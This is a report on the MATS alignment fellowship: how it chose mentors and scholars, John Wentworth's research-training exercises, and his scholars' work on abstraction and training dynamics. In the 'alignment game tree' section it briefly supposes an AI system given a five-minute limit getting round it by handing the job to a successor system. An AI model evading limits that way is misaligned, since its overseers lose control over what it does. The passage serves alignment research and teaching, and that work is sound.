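In the cohorts whose mentors are known, the number working on agent foundations stayed between zero and four, while the total grew from seven to a hundred. Their share was highest in winter 2022–23, when four of MATS's 17 mentors, nearly a quarter, worked on foundations. In summer 2026, it was about 2%. Counting mentors probably exaggerates the decline, since by 2026 some large streams had many mentors who supervised projects jointly, but most of MATS's growth was clearly in other research areas.

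MATS reported that in summer 2023 about a third of the projects evaluated AI models or demonstrated what the models could do. Another fifth were in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network computes its answers. The next winter, 52% of the scholars' final presentations featured interpretability. MATS thought this was too much and planned to reduce it, but it said it would add mentors in AI governance rather than agent foundations.

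The organizers generally expected more from projects that test ideas on real AI systems, and they backed speculative agendas partly as a hedge. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* lists what the organizers considered when choosing mentors. They asked how much the agenda was likely to reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it had "exploration value", meaning it might help the field change direction if current approaches failed. They also considered the candidate's experience, what the candidate would do without MATS, and how the choice would shape the wider field.

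Some of these considerations favour agent foundations. If current methods fail, the field will need other ideas. MATS also saw less reason to support mentors who already had a good supply of students from universities, which foundations researchers seldom had. Other considerations count against agent foundations, because it is hard to estimate how much a theory of abstraction will reduce the risk from AI, and trusted experts disagreed about Wentworth's theory.

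MATS chose its mentors before its scholars, and the number of scholars it could afford depended partly on how much funders liked those mentors. It then gave places to the mentors with whom it thought one more scholar would do the most good. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a new mentor got one, but a new mentor's first scholar could take priority over an experienced mentor's eighth. Of the mentors surveyed, 95% said another scholar would take time from their own projects.

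MATS worried that, with about 60 scholars a season in a small field, supporting too many mentors with one style of research could accidentally change what the field worked on. This is a reason to support varied styles of research, but it doesn't determine how much of the program should go to agent foundations.

Competition among mentors also increased. MATS turned away no prospective mentors in summer 2022. According to MATS, 115 people applied to be mentors for summer 2025, and the cohort had 57 mentors. Because applicants had to join a mentor's stream, an agenda that lost its mentor usually had no way to get students, however many applicants wanted to work on it.

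### From mentors' questions to central review

The 2022 system changed gradually. By winter 2023–24, most streams no longer had a training period before the research began. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, kept one and used it to choose ten scholars from 30 trainees. Other mentors had to rely more on the applications. MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants that season, and acceptance rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6% to 33%. MATS also hired a testing company to check the programming ability of some applicants to experimental streams.

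For summer 2024, applicants filled in a general form and later chose mentors, some of whom set problems that took up to ten hours. One applicant wrote in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* that the general form was quick to fill out and that the mentors' written questions arrived weeks later. As late as July 2025, applicants wrote separate answers for each stream, and mentors judged them mainly on those answers.

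Central review began in summer 2026. Applicants described their background and motivation and picked one or more broad research areas, called tracks. A language model screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest against written criteria, and those scores largely determined who could apply to particular streams. Finally, each stream reviewed its own applicants and ranked its choices.

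MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants, of whom 1,991 passed the first screen and 804 reached the streams. The streams ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers. Of the 687 people who chose the Theory track, 600 passed the first screen, 229 reached the streams, 75 were ranked by at least one stream and 36 received offers. Many of the 687 had also chosen other tracks, so the 36 offers weren't necessarily for theoretical research.

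Theory applicants were slightly less likely to receive an offer than applicants to the Empirical track, which covers experiments on AI systems (5.2% against 6.4%). They were less likely to get through the central stages to the streams (33% against 38%), mostly because a smaller share passed the first screen (87% against 95%). Theory applicants who reached the streams were more likely to be ranked (33% against 23%), but those who were ranked were less likely to receive an offer (48% against 73%).

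The scoring formula MATS published is for the Empirical track. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* gives research skills 50% of the weight, technical ability 35%, and soft skills, such as communication, 15%. Mathematics makes up a fifth of the technical part, or 7% of the total. Research experience in a distant field counts for 60% of its normal value. The formula is a sensible way to find people to run experiments on language models, but would be a poor way to find someone for a stream like Wentworth's.

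Foundations mentors seem to have wanted something other than what the central score measured. MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares each stream's ranking of applicants with the central score. A correlation of 1 means the two orders were the same, and 0 means they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.15 for Abram Demski and 0.25 for Richard Ngo, another foundations mentor. Ngo's ranking followed the mathematics score much more closely, at 0.67. Each of them ranked only 13 people, so the differences could be due to chance.

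There is also little evidence that any of these methods picks the best researchers. *MATS fellow selection* compared application information with mentors' later ratings in three earlier cohorts and found that the information explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The programming test predicted who got in but not how highly mentors rated them. The average rating had also stayed about the same for four cohorts. Mentors' own questions were a noisy way to choose scholars too, but in 2022 they at least let an agent foundations mentor decide what the first test measured.

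### The Theory track in autumn 2026

For the autumn program, MATS again had applicants choose tracks first and streams later. Theory was one of seven tracks, which also included biosecurity and founding new organizations. Applicants could not use language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test allowed it.

MATS doubts that experiments alone will be enough. It also argues that mathematical and philosophical results on questions such as what agency is and when to trust an AI system will matter once these systems are far more capable. This is a reason to fund some theory, but it doesn't show which theories will last.

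Applicants to the track should be able to direct their own research, write clearly about abstract ideas and handle problems where finding the right formal definition is part of the work. Scholars must produce something concrete, such as a proof or a technical report, by the end of the ten weeks, although MATS expects many of them to need longer.

Two of the eight streams were clearly in agent foundations. Demski's stream studied when one learning system with limited computing power should come to trust another. He rated applicants roughly by philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, because applicants without mathematics would struggle to check proofs, and those without philosophy might not see which theorems were worth proving. Scholars had some choice of project and aimed to settle on one by the second week.

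Another stream studied how agents model, threaten and merge with one another. MATS's *Richard Ngo* describes closely matching research on a theory of "coalitional agency", which treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents. The theory is Ngo's own, though it resembles the subagents Wentworth used to describe markets.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, offered places on its attempt to explain mechanically how neural networks behave. Other streams used simplified models to study the effects of training, looked for ways AI systems could prove their answers correct, or tried to improve AI reasoning on questions with no checkable answer. Another stream studied whether AI systems could have moral status.

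The eighth stream did work on abstraction. Its mentors, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, study networks trained to predict the next word or symbol in a sequence. To predict well, a network has to track the probability that the process producing the sequence is in each of its hidden states. Plotted as points in space, these probabilities form a geometric pattern, and Riechers and Shai found the same pattern in the networks' internal activity. They also report that such networks divide their world into parts and learn abstractions. They wanted scholars to extend the theory.

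Riechers and Shai's question is close to Wentworth's, since both concern what structure a system will find in the world by learning to predict it. But Riechers and Shai can look in trained networks for the pattern they predict, whereas Wentworth began with conditions that a good concept should meet. None of the eight stream descriptions mentions natural latents or selection theorems. A scholar who wanted to work on either would have had to persuade one of these mentors to take on the project.

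## How John Wentworth trained his cohorts

Before he mentored for MATS, Wentworth tried to train one researcher, Aysajan, who had a doctorate in operations research and taught at a Canadian business school. Aysajan had asked on the forum LessWrong whether he could be someone's apprentice, and Wentworth had been planning to look for one. In *The Apprentice Experiment*, Wentworth explains why he wanted to train a newcomer instead of searching for a fully trained researcher.

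Wentworth thought that a field without settled methods needs people with many different skills, and that such people are very hard to find. If four unrelated skills are each found in one person in ten, only one person in 10,000 has all four. Requiring a fifth makes the search ten times longer, while teaching it adds only the time it takes to learn. He also thought that good researchers do much of their work by habit and wouldn't think to explain it, so an apprentice would have to watch, try things and get feedback, ideally every day.

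Wentworth did not decide in advance how to measure success, because he expected a good result to be obvious. He and Aysajan began with problems outside alignment because Wentworth thought alignment was too difficult to practice on. For example, Aysajan took Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from a few assumptions about how beliefs should behave, and looked for other systems that satisfied the same assumptions.

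After his first summer at MATS, Wentworth wrote that he didn't think the cycle of practice on hard problems had ever properly started. He had let Aysajan choose what to work on and now thought he should have assigned the problems, at least early on. He had also taught technical material before noticing that Aysajan didn't habitually think up a concrete example for each abstract idea, a habit that would have made the material much more useful. Wentworth had tried about half of his 2022 MATS exercises with Aysajan, and he wrote several others to fill gaps he had noticed.

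### Teams of three

Wentworth used the summer 2022 cohort to test his best guesses about how to produce strong researchers, which he set out in *MATS Models* (2022). He put his scholars in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator". A distillitator (from "distiller" and "facilitator") draws out colleagues' ideas in conversation and then writes them up for others.

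Wentworth got his reason for pairing theory with experiment from the writer Jason Crawford's account of the transistor. Researchers noticed something odd about semiconductors, came up with a theory to explain it and built a device based on the theory. When the device behaved in a new, unexpected way, they went back to theorizing.

Wentworth paired specialists in theory with specialists in experiments, since few people are good at both. He explains the value of combining the two in terms of information. The answer to a yes-or-no question can at best halve the number of theories still in contention, so picking one theory out of a million equally plausible ones takes about 20 answers. Experiments can provide many answers, but there are so many things to vary and measure that someone would never finish without a theory to narrow down where to look.

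Wentworth based the distillitator's role partly on ideas from Nate Soares, though he hadn't checked that Soares would endorse his version. On this view, at most two people can work on turning a vague intuition into mathematics, and one of them should only facilitate. The facilitator asks for examples and repeats the idea back until both people have the same thing in mind. The facilitator should not propose solutions, because it is easy to accidentally replace someone's half-formed idea with another person's. Eli Tyre, who coined the name, had wanted people who could both write distillations and help others find the source of a disagreement. Wentworth argues that these are the same skill, since both depend on keeping track of what is in another person's head.

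Wentworth chose groups of three because he thought that in a larger group someone is always just watching. The roles were loose, and everyone was supposed to try everything, but a theorist had to make sure that the mathematics got done when nobody else was doing it. Experimentalists were the easiest to recruit because their experience shows on a résumé. Theorists were the hardest to recognize, partly because they are usually bad at explaining their ideas.

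By the end of the summer, Wentworth was more convinced that small teams and full-time attention mattered. Groups of about three people working on the same problems in the same room were far more focused than people in other arrangements, and took the same amount of his time.

The next cohort's training course, which Rohan recorded day by day, offered little of that because it consisted of short online workshops. The course ran from early November to mid-December 2022, since Thanksgiving fell in its third week. Participants worked in pairs and small groups, but Rohan doesn't mention fixed roles, and they formed project groups only in the last week. They did try each kind of work, with a week each for experiments, writing and theory. Rohan preferred theory and writing.

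### Exercises in general research skill

Most of the exercises would be useful in any science. Wentworth thought they all trained people to keep track of extra information while doing something else.

In the exercise on prototypical examples, participants read the abstract of a paper from an unfamiliar field and stopped after each sentence to describe a concrete example of what it might mean. A partner was supposed to complain whenever the example was too vague, but Wentworth found that practically nobody complained enough.

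The winter group started with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a closed disc to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Rotating the disc leaves the centre in place, and shrinking it toward a point on the edge leaves that point in place. Examples also show why a theorem needs its conditions. If the disc has a hole at its centre, a quarter turn moves every remaining point, so the theorem doesn't hold for discs with holes.

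In a similar drill, the "framing" exercise, participants had to find three examples of a concept, such as stable equilibrium, unlike any they had thought of before. They then worked out what the concept drew attention to in each case. Wentworth believed that people often fail to apply mathematics because they don't notice when it fits a new situation. The exercise gets harder as people improve because they have already used up the easy examples.

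In one exercise, programmers estimated how long each part of a program would take to run, assuming a billion steps per second. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices in the ordinary way requires a billion multiplications, so it should take roughly a second. Participants could then run the program to check their estimates. In another exercise, Wentworth released a metal ball down a toy-car ramp on a table, and groups had to place a cup on the floor where the ball would land. They could ask for any measurements and aimed to succeed on the first try.

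Fast experiment design was more unusual. Participants took a concept or argument and looked for a quick way to probe it. Wentworth discouraged them from testing a single hypothesis, since a yes-or-no result gives at most one bit of information. He wanted them to look at the system in a way that would settle the question and might also reveal something they hadn't thought to ask about.

Wentworth's example was to calculate the largest singular values of a matrix inside a neural network. These numbers measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. If one is much larger than the rest, nearly all the signal that gets through lies along one direction, so the network has a bottleneck there. If three are large, the researcher learns something that a test for a single bottleneck would have missed. Wentworth admitted that the exercise depended heavily on him telling each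 group whether its idea was the right kind.

Writing took up a week of the winter course. Each participant chose a piece of mathematics slightly beyond their grasp, learned it and wrote a distillation of it. Partners read the drafts and described what they pictured, so that the writer could compare it with the intended picture. Wentworth's favourite writing advice was to put a concrete example before every abstract statement, though he admitted he often didn't bother.

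### From a party to a conjecture

Wentworth also ran a workshop on turning an intuition into a provable claim. Participants worked in pairs, with one supplying the idea and the other facilitating. *MATS Models* includes a worked example that begins with a party host who wants ten people to be in one room on a particular night, when they could all be doing many other things.

The host then makes the concrete claim that the party won't happen unless all ten calendar invitations give the same time and place. During this stage, the facilitator keeps asking what each phrase physically refers to.

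The host then gives a general version. If a system steers part of the world into a small set of possible states, its actions must consistently "point in the same direction". The facilitator makes the host repeat this slowly and asks what kind of thing each part of the statement is. An action is easy enough to describe, but it isn't clear what a direction would be.

In the formal version, X is the state of the world that results, and P′ is a probability distribution over states in which the party succeeds. The host can score an action by E[log P′(X)], the average, over the action's possible results, of the logarithm of the probability that P′ assigns to each. An action scores high if it tends to lead to states that are likely under P′. Actions "point in the same direction" if they do well on this shared measure, so the claim becomes that many of the host's actions must score above some high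 percentile.

The last step is to "wiggle" the example, which means changing whatever the mathematics allows and checking that the example still makes sense. The host could move the party to Saturday, as long as all the invitations changed together. The formal version allows for this, because a different P′ gives high scores to a different set of invitations.

If P′ gives failed parties a probability of zero, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity, so any action with even a tiny chance of failure scores minus infinity. If a guest might fall ill, a good invitation therefore scores no better than a useless one. Giving failed parties a small positive probability would fix this. "Many" and "some high percentile" also need numbers before anyone could attempt a proof.

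The example is rough, but it has the two parts a conjecture needs: an assumption that a system steers the world into a small set of states, and a conclusion about the system's actions. Many participants in the winter course made an intuitive concept precise but never said what followed from it, so they had nothing to prove.

Earlier that week, for instance, they had been trying to define the boundary of an agent, an idea from an essay by Andrew Critch. A conjecture would have to go beyond the definition and claim, for example, that nobody can control an agent's behaviour without crossing its boundary. Rohan couldn't think of a suitable conjecture in time and practised on a statement that didn't make much sense, but found the exercise exciting and wanted to try it again. In a comment on Rohan's record, Wentworth called this the only workshop whose design he had really got wrong. He had run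 it before with people chosen differently, who had needed different help, and thought he should have put much more emphasis on deriving one set of properties from another.

### Exercises about what alignment requires

Other exercises reflected Wentworth's own opinions about alignment, though some did so only slightly. In one, participants wrote down everything they could think of about a topic, including hunches, possible experiments and where each idea had come from. They were supposed to work fast, tolerate mistakes and not worry yet about solving alignment. They then used what they had written as material for later exercises. Soares had recommended something similar, and the technique would work for any subject.

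In summer 2022, Wentworth's writing exercise was about the general properties of systems produced by selection processes, such as evolution and the training of neural networks. Selection theorems are about these properties. His sample list of topics included subagents and natural abstractions. The winter group could write about anything in alignment or agency. Rohan thought the exercise was great but wanted more than an hour for it.

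Participants also looked for existing evidence about alignment proposals by finding the closest analogy in ordinary life. One proposal is to have two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and the analogy was a jury trial. Wentworth thought the unreliability of juries was a bad sign for debate. Rohan was inclined to agree but wanted to hear the best case for debate before dismissing it. The method depends heavily on the choice of analogy, and Rohan found it difficult to find good ones for some proposals.

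In the hypercomputer exercise, participants imagined a device on a USB stick that could run any program almost instantly. They then chose one of six programs to write. One would find the parts of a neural network that represent human concepts. Another would work out a bacterium's model of the world and its goals from a detailed physical description. In a third, two copies of a program, which might have learned from different data, would have to agree on an object that neither could see directly.

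These are close to the questions behind Wentworth's research. Because the programs could use unlimited computing power, participants couldn't blame a slow computer if they failed to answer them. They could outline a program and leave difficult functions blank, as long as they thought about the inputs and outputs. Someone writing the program to find human concepts would soon need a function that returns a concept, and would have to decide what sort of object a concept is. The exercise was meant to make participants run into such obstacles, but Rohan couldn't get far enough into any of the programs to find them.

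### The alignment game tree

The alignment game tree exercise most clearly reflected Wentworth's view of the problem. One person listed proposals for aligning AI, and others tried to find flaws in them. The proposer could fix the flaws, the critics could attack the fixes, and so on, with each reply indented below the one before. When the list became unmanageable, participants looked for difficulties that had come up in many places.

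An unsigned document titled *Alignment Game Tree* gives an idea of the result. One proposal is to let an AI system work on a task for only five minutes with limited resources. A critic objects that the system could hand the job to another system. Banning such successors would require a rigorous definition of "successor". The proposer could instead make the system truly care about finishing within five minutes, but a critic suspects that defining this would be as hard as aligning the AI.

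Another branch is a proposal to develop a part of the AI that holds human values. The objection is that nobody would know whether that part had formed. A third is to use a mathematical definition of agency to recognize a network's goals, but people might misunderstand the goals they found. Both proposals face much the same problem, because people can't tell what the contents of an AI system's mind refer to.

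Wentworth wanted participants to notice this kind of repetition. He thought most newcomers waste years on dead ends or low-value problems, and that the game tree could bring them sooner to the obstacles almost every plan runs into. His main example was ontology identification. He pointed out that he, Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had started from very different places and all ended up working on essentially this problem.

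Christiano had used a similar method, "builder/breaker", in which one side proposes a plan and the other looks for a counterexample. By Wentworth's account, Christiano reached ontology identification within months of adopting it. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes how such a game can start with informal plans and objections and become more formal. This could take a player from arguing about strategy to working on the kind of definitions studied in agent foundations.

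In the summer of 2022, about fifteen people built a single tree in a shared document. Wentworth found it "delightfully chaotic", but many of them complained that they couldn't manage it. In the winter course, participants played in groups of two or three, once in the first week and again in the fifth. Before the second round, Wentworth suggested reading parts of "List of Lethalities", a catalogue by MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, of reasons to expect alignment to fail, and "Why Not Just...", a series of Wentworth's own criticisms of popular proposals. Participants were to pick whatever most directly challenged their favorite strategies. This tested their ideas harder, but it also meant that some of the recurring objections came from the reading list.

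A participant also has to decide when an objection is strong enough to reject a proposal. In the comments on *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), Wentworth warned against defending a plan by arguing that one particular failure is unlikely. He thought a single failure usually represents a broad class of failures, and that a plan that any surprise can defeat will fail in practice. Quintin Pope, who became a MATS mentor that winter, thought people in alignment dismissed ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons, because it is very hard to reason correctly without experiments. Wentworth replied that nobody in such a young field could prove that an idea would work or that it would fail, and that most people should ignore ideas that look unlikely to succeed.

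The "bad ideas" of his title were mostly versions of training an AI system to help align AI. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning suggest one of these first, and that most newcomers take around five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful. Evan Hubinger, another MATS mentor, replied that these ideas were neither crazy nor bad. He considered them research topics that were reasonable to work on but too broad to count as solutions. A scholar in Wentworth's stream could therefore be taught that a proposal was a dead end when another MATS mentor considered it a good place to start.

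Wentworth's "very tentative and subjective" impression was that his summer training had saved the typical participant about three years. He based this on their project ideas, which seemed to him about as good as those of people three years further along. Most participants had also changed projects or strategies several times. But Wentworth himself judged which ideas were mature, so the estimate partly measures how far his scholars had come to share his judgment.

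The exercise could also be applied to Wentworth's own ideas. In *Technical alignment game tree draft*, a MATS alumnus considers "retargeting the search", Wentworth's proposal to find the part of a network that searches for plans and point it at a goal people have chosen. The alumnus objects that people will probably never understand networks well enough to do this, and that anyone who did might be able to build a safer search from scratch.

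### Training a "shoulder John"

Wentworth later added an exercise he called "train a shoulder John" to *MATS Models*. The name refers to a technique that Duncan Sabien, a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality, described in *Shoulder Advisors 101* (2021). A shoulder advisor is an imagined version of a real person that someone can consult when the real person isn't there. Sabien suggests building one by predicting how the person will answer a question, hearing the actual answer, and correcting the imagined version when the prediction was wrong.

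Participants in the summer program spent two days building a mental model of Wentworth, or "shoulder John", and a third building one of Yudkowsky. A participant with a good "shoulder John" could anticipate Wentworth's objections without asking him. To help them, Wentworth gave them intensive feedback, which he otherwise avoided because he didn't want them to get used to deferring to him. He thought people should usually test their plans with peers, whose judgment they would be more willing to question.

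Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, worried about teaching students to imagine a mentor's voice. He suspected that too many people had already trained a "shoulder Eliezer" and were thinking in a crude version of Yudkowsky's terms. Wentworth replied that he had chosen the idea of an advisor to keep his opinions separate from the participants' own. Several times when he disagreed with a participant, they answered that their "John model" had said the same thing, which suggested that they had predicted his view without adopting it. He acknowledged that this evidence was indirect. It also doesn't show whether participants who agreed with him were persuaded by his arguments or deferring to him.

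Wentworth considered the exercise too demanding for most other groups to copy, and Rohan's record of the winter course doesn't include it. The nearest equivalent came in the last week, when participants went on a virtual stage to hear what Wentworth thought of their plans. Rohan thought most of the value came from interesting things Wentworth happened to say, and that people could get the same from reading Wentworth's posts.

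The same course, however, had opened with an exercise in disagreement. Participants paired up, found a point about alignment on which they disagreed, and discussed it for about ten minutes before changing partners. Nobody could use the same disagreement twice. Rohan realized during the exercise that they had few opinions of their own about alignment.

### Too little time

The experiment week was the hardest part of the winter course for Rohan and some others. Before it began, participants trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. They then had to find out how much they could change its internal numbers, or parameters, without making it worse.

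One way to do this uses the Hessian, a table of numbers that describes how the network's error curves as the parameters change. Its eigenvalues show how steeply the error rises in different directions. If many are close to zero, a wide range of parameters works about equally well. The calculation is demanding even for a small network, since the full Hessian for 40,000 parameters has 1.6 billion entries.

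Participants had one session for the calculation. In the next, they read the abstracts of other people's experiments and looked for ways the researchers might not be measuring what they thought. In the session after that, they worked out what they themselves had measured. Rohan didn't get far with either the calculation or its interpretation, and another participant reported struggling to finish the same exercises. Wentworth agreed that many of the workshops had needed more time and attention than he gave them. He later recorded lectures on applied linear algebra that covered what had confused people, but they came too late to help that cohort.

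Rohan had trouble with other exercises too. Rohan was supposed to post the distillation for writing week online before the following week, but spent the time learning about transformers, the type of network behind language models, and didn't finish writing. Rohan also came up with little of interest in a session on inventing an instrument that would do for alignment what the microscope did for biology. The game tree was difficult for someone who didn't already know the main proposals and their weaknesses. Rohan still described the course as a very good experience, and several of the unfinished exercises seemed among the most worth repeating.

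Wentworth applied only some of what he had learned from Aysajan. Participants didn't choose projects until the last week, which fits his conclusion that he had brought up project choice too early before. But they practiced with prototypical examples in the third week, after the experiments, even though he now thought this practice should come before technical study.

In *MATS Models*, Wentworth wrote that participants got a lot out of doing each workshop once, but he had no idea how often people needed to repeat the workshops or whether the skills would last. The summer training had lasted only three weeks, and he thought producing researchers with skills like his own would take more like a year.

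Students would spend much of that year on technical subjects. Wentworth guessed that framing exercises could provide 80% of the benefit in much less time, but someone would first have to go through all the subjects and write the exercises. Students would spend the rest of the year trying to solve very hard problems outright, even though they would probably fail. He thought this would teach them to look for a real insight into a problem instead of applying standard tools and hoping they work.

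Wentworth had spent at least a month on each of five such problems, including the Collatz conjecture (a famous puzzle about sequences of whole numbers) and finding a fast way to factor large numbers. That is at least five months in total, longer than the whole of MATS. He had planned the same kind of practice for Aysajan, but neither Wentworth's account of the summer nor Rohan's account of the winter includes any.

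## What scholars produced on abstraction and selection theorems

Wentworth's scholars posted their research on LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. At least seven research posts from 2022 and 2023 credit MATS and name Wentworth as the mentor. Three are about abstraction, and none is strictly about selection theorems. Three of the seven came out of the short research sprint in the summer of 2022.

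Seven is a minimum, because LessWrong's *MATS Program* list, which has hundreds of posts from or about the fellowship, gives dates and votes but not mentors. Some other posts from those years have titles close to Wentworth's interests, such as Stephen Fowler's "Identification of Natural Modularity" from June 2022. A complete count would require checking which stream each author was in.

The lack of selection theorems is surprising, since Wentworth recommended them to newcomers and set his first cohort a writing exercise about them. None of the fourteen posts on the Alignment Forum's *Selection Theorems* tag page is on the MATS list. But one user tagged twelve of the fourteen, so a relevant post could be missing because nobody tagged it. One good candidate is "Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences", which LessWrong dates to August 2023 and lists under MATS. Its title suggests it belongs to the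 dispute over whether gaps in an agent's preferences let others exploit it. If the author was in Wentworth's stream, the count for selection theorems should be one.

### Carrying a concept from one model to another

A concept might be easier to find in a small model than in a large one. In *Translating between Latent Spaces* (2022), scholars from the summer sprint tried to use the small model's version of a concept to find it in the large one.

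They began with coloured circles moving along a row of ten cells. One model of this world stores where the circles are and which way the blue ones are going. The other stores only each cell's state, a number from 0 to 5. The direction is trivial to read from the first model, because it is the third number in the model's description. In the second model, the blue circles are moving right if any cell is in state 4 or 5, and left if any cell is in state 2 or 3.

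Someone who didn't know that rule could learn it from examples. They would run both models on the same sequences, label each sequence with the direction stored in the first model, and train a simple program to predict the labels from the second model's states.

With unlimited examples, the scholars could write the answer as a formula. Let l₁ and l₂ be the functions that turn an observation into each model's internal state, and let c₁ read the concept from the first model. To read it from a state z of the second model, the scholars use

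c₂(z) = c₁(l₁(l₂⁻¹(z))).

This works back from z to the observation that produced it, feeds that observation to the first model and reads off the direction.

The formula requires the second model to assign a different state to each observation, so that no information is lost. The scholars acknowledged that this is a strong assumption. It also fits poorly with a theory of abstraction, since abstractions are useful because they leave most things out. If no information is lost, the formula can translate any concept, however contrived, so it can't help distinguish natural concepts from unnatural ones. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem on natural latents avoids this problem by placing its conditions on the concept instead of the whole model.

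The scholars then trained two autoencoders on small pictures of clothes. An autoencoder compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, then approximately redraws it from the list. Both autoencoders could use up to 20 numbers per picture, but the smaller one usually used five and the larger one ten.

To find "shoe height", the scholars took a whitened picture of a shoe, added two pixels to the top and used the difference between the two lists as a direction to move in. In the smaller network, moving that way made the shoe taller, and this roughly worked for an ordinary picture too. In the larger network, the shoe also became brighter. The scholars found a direction for brightness and tried to separate it from height by removing the overlap, but this didn't work.

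One of Wentworth's scholars followed this up with an experiment on sleeves, in a post about which ideas come naturally to people. Asked for something between a short-sleeved and a long-sleeved top, most people would draw medium sleeves. An autoencoder trained on the same clothes instead faded out the long sleeves while short ones appeared on top of them. The training pictures included no medium sleeves, so the network did not need a concept of sleeve length. Both experiments were very small, but they show that a network can redraw clothes fairly well without dividing them up as a person would.

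### Searching for a concept by its shape

The most developed piece on abstraction, "Searching for a model's concepts by their shape" (2023), came from the next cohort. Kaarel Hänni wrote it for a team in Wentworth's stream. The team kept the roles from the first summer but had four members instead of three: a theorist (Hänni), two experimentalists (Walter Laurito and Kay Kozaronek) and a "distiller/facilitator" (Georgios Kaklamanos). June Ku and Alex Mennen, who collaborated from outside the team, contributed many of the ideas.

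The usual way to find a concept in a network is to give the network labelled examples and look for internal activity that matches the labels. This is impossible when people don't know the right labels, as with an AI system's own preferences. The method also assumes that the network sorts things the way the labellers did.

Hänni's alternative grew out of a method that Collin Burns and three colleagues had published in 2022. They gave a language model pairs of statements and their negations, and searched its internal activity for a quantity that was usually high for one statement in each pair and low for the other. They didn't label which statements were true, but the quantity they found matched the truth fairly well.

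Hänni wanted to do the same for other concepts. Researchers would write down the relations a concept should satisfy, turn each into an equation, and search the network for features that come closest to satisfying them all.

Hänni compares this to Ramsification, a way of giving meaning to a theory's undefined terms. Suppose a theory says that electrons have charge, that things with charge tickle people and that electrons cause lightning. Ramsification gives "electron" and "charge" whatever meanings make as many of these statements true as possible. Some absurdly complicated meanings would probably also fit, so he suggests considering only features that have already proved useful to a trained network.

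Logic provides one set of relations. For example, P, "if P then Q" and "not Q" can't all be true. If each gets a score from 0 for false to 1 for true, the product of the three scores should be close to zero. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 give a product of 0.648, which would count heavily against a feature. If the last score were 0.1, the product would be only 0.081.

Another of Hänni's examples is a network trained to predict how physical systems move. Researchers could look for quantities that stay constant over time within each system but differ between systems, then check whether they had found energy and momentum. They might find mixtures instead, since a combination of conserved quantities is also conserved.

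Researchers could test whether a game-playing network plans ahead by using the fact that a position is worth as much as the best move available from it. Hänni proposed trying this with a network that plays CoinRun, a simple platform game.

Preferences are harder. The utility of a gamble should be the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability, but Hänni points out that the expected value of any other quantity obeys the same rule. If someone tosses a coin to choose between two holidays, the expected rainfall is also the average for the two destinations. A search could return rainfall instead of the system's preferences. Hänni suggests training or prompting the system to make its preferences more prominent, but that wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

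This approach shares Wentworth's hope that useful concepts have a mathematical form that people can search for. But Hänni's method needs new relations for each concept, whereas a natural latent always has to meet the same two conditions. It is fairly clear what the relations should be for truth or energy, but much less clear for "tree".

Hänni published the framework before anyone had run any of the new experiments, and he warned that it might lead to nothing. The post received 51 points from readers' votes and no comments. A request for comments on extending Burns's method, posted a month earlier, is probably the "previous post" that Hänni mentions, and would bring the stream's total to eight. MATS scholars were still publishing on how to draw out a model's knowledge without labels in early 2026, but the titles of those posts don't show a connection to Hänni's.

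### What training favours

Some of the sprint teams studied why training produces one network rather than another. Of the work in the known posts, this is the closest to selection theorems, since training is a form of selection.

Two networks with very different parameters can perform equally well. In *Race Along Rashomon Ridge* (2022), scholars considered whether a series of small parameter changes can always turn one such network into the other without performance ever getting worse. They called the set of equally good networks a Rashomon ridge.

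Another team spent eight days on a common argument about the shape of these sets. If a network stores its training data efficiently, it needs fewer of its parameters, so the others can vary without increasing the error. Efficient networks should therefore lie in broad, flat basins, where training is likely to end up.

*Broad Basins and Data Compression* (2022) tested part of this on tiny networks that learned XOR, a rule that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The team trained networks from 150 random starting points and counted the directions in which the parameters could change without much effect. They did this using the near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian, as Wentworth's winter course later did.

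The team expected most runs to end in the basins with the most free directions, because smaller basins should be almost impossible to hit, just as a dart will practically never land exactly on a given line. But the most common number of free directions was slightly below the maximum, and runs on wider networks reached the maximum less often. The scholars suggested several explanations, including that there might be more copies of the slightly smaller basins, but had no time to test them.

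A reader objected that counting free directions ignores the sides of a basin. A wide, sloping pit that comes to a point is easier to fall into than a narrow hole in a flat floor. If the objection is right, the surprising result may be due more to the measure than to training.

The team also proposed a more general measure, the difference in bits between the networks that training produces and those someone would have expected before seeing the data. But the argument for it was nearly circular. It relied on the claim that training favours networks with short descriptions, but the length of a description depends on those prior expectations, which the scholars couldn't yet specify. They thought all their findings were probably already known to specialists.

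Vivek Hebbar worked on this at MATS before Wentworth's scholars did, while he was in Evan Hubinger's stream. *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, which he published in May 2022, explains how losing information can make a basin flatter. To fit four data points exactly, a network with nine parameters has to satisfy four conditions, which normally leaves five directions in which the parameters can change without worsening the fit. If the network discards information that distinguishes the data points, some of the conditions may overlap, leaving more of these directions. Hebbar thanked Wentworth for feedback, so people in different streams were already sharing ideas.

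Udell, Park and NickyP (2022) reported another sprint project in *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*. It isn't in the count because they don't name their mentor. They guessed that all the networks on a ridge share a "skeleton", a small core of connections that produces their behavior. If so, removing the unnecessary connections from two of these networks should make them more alike.

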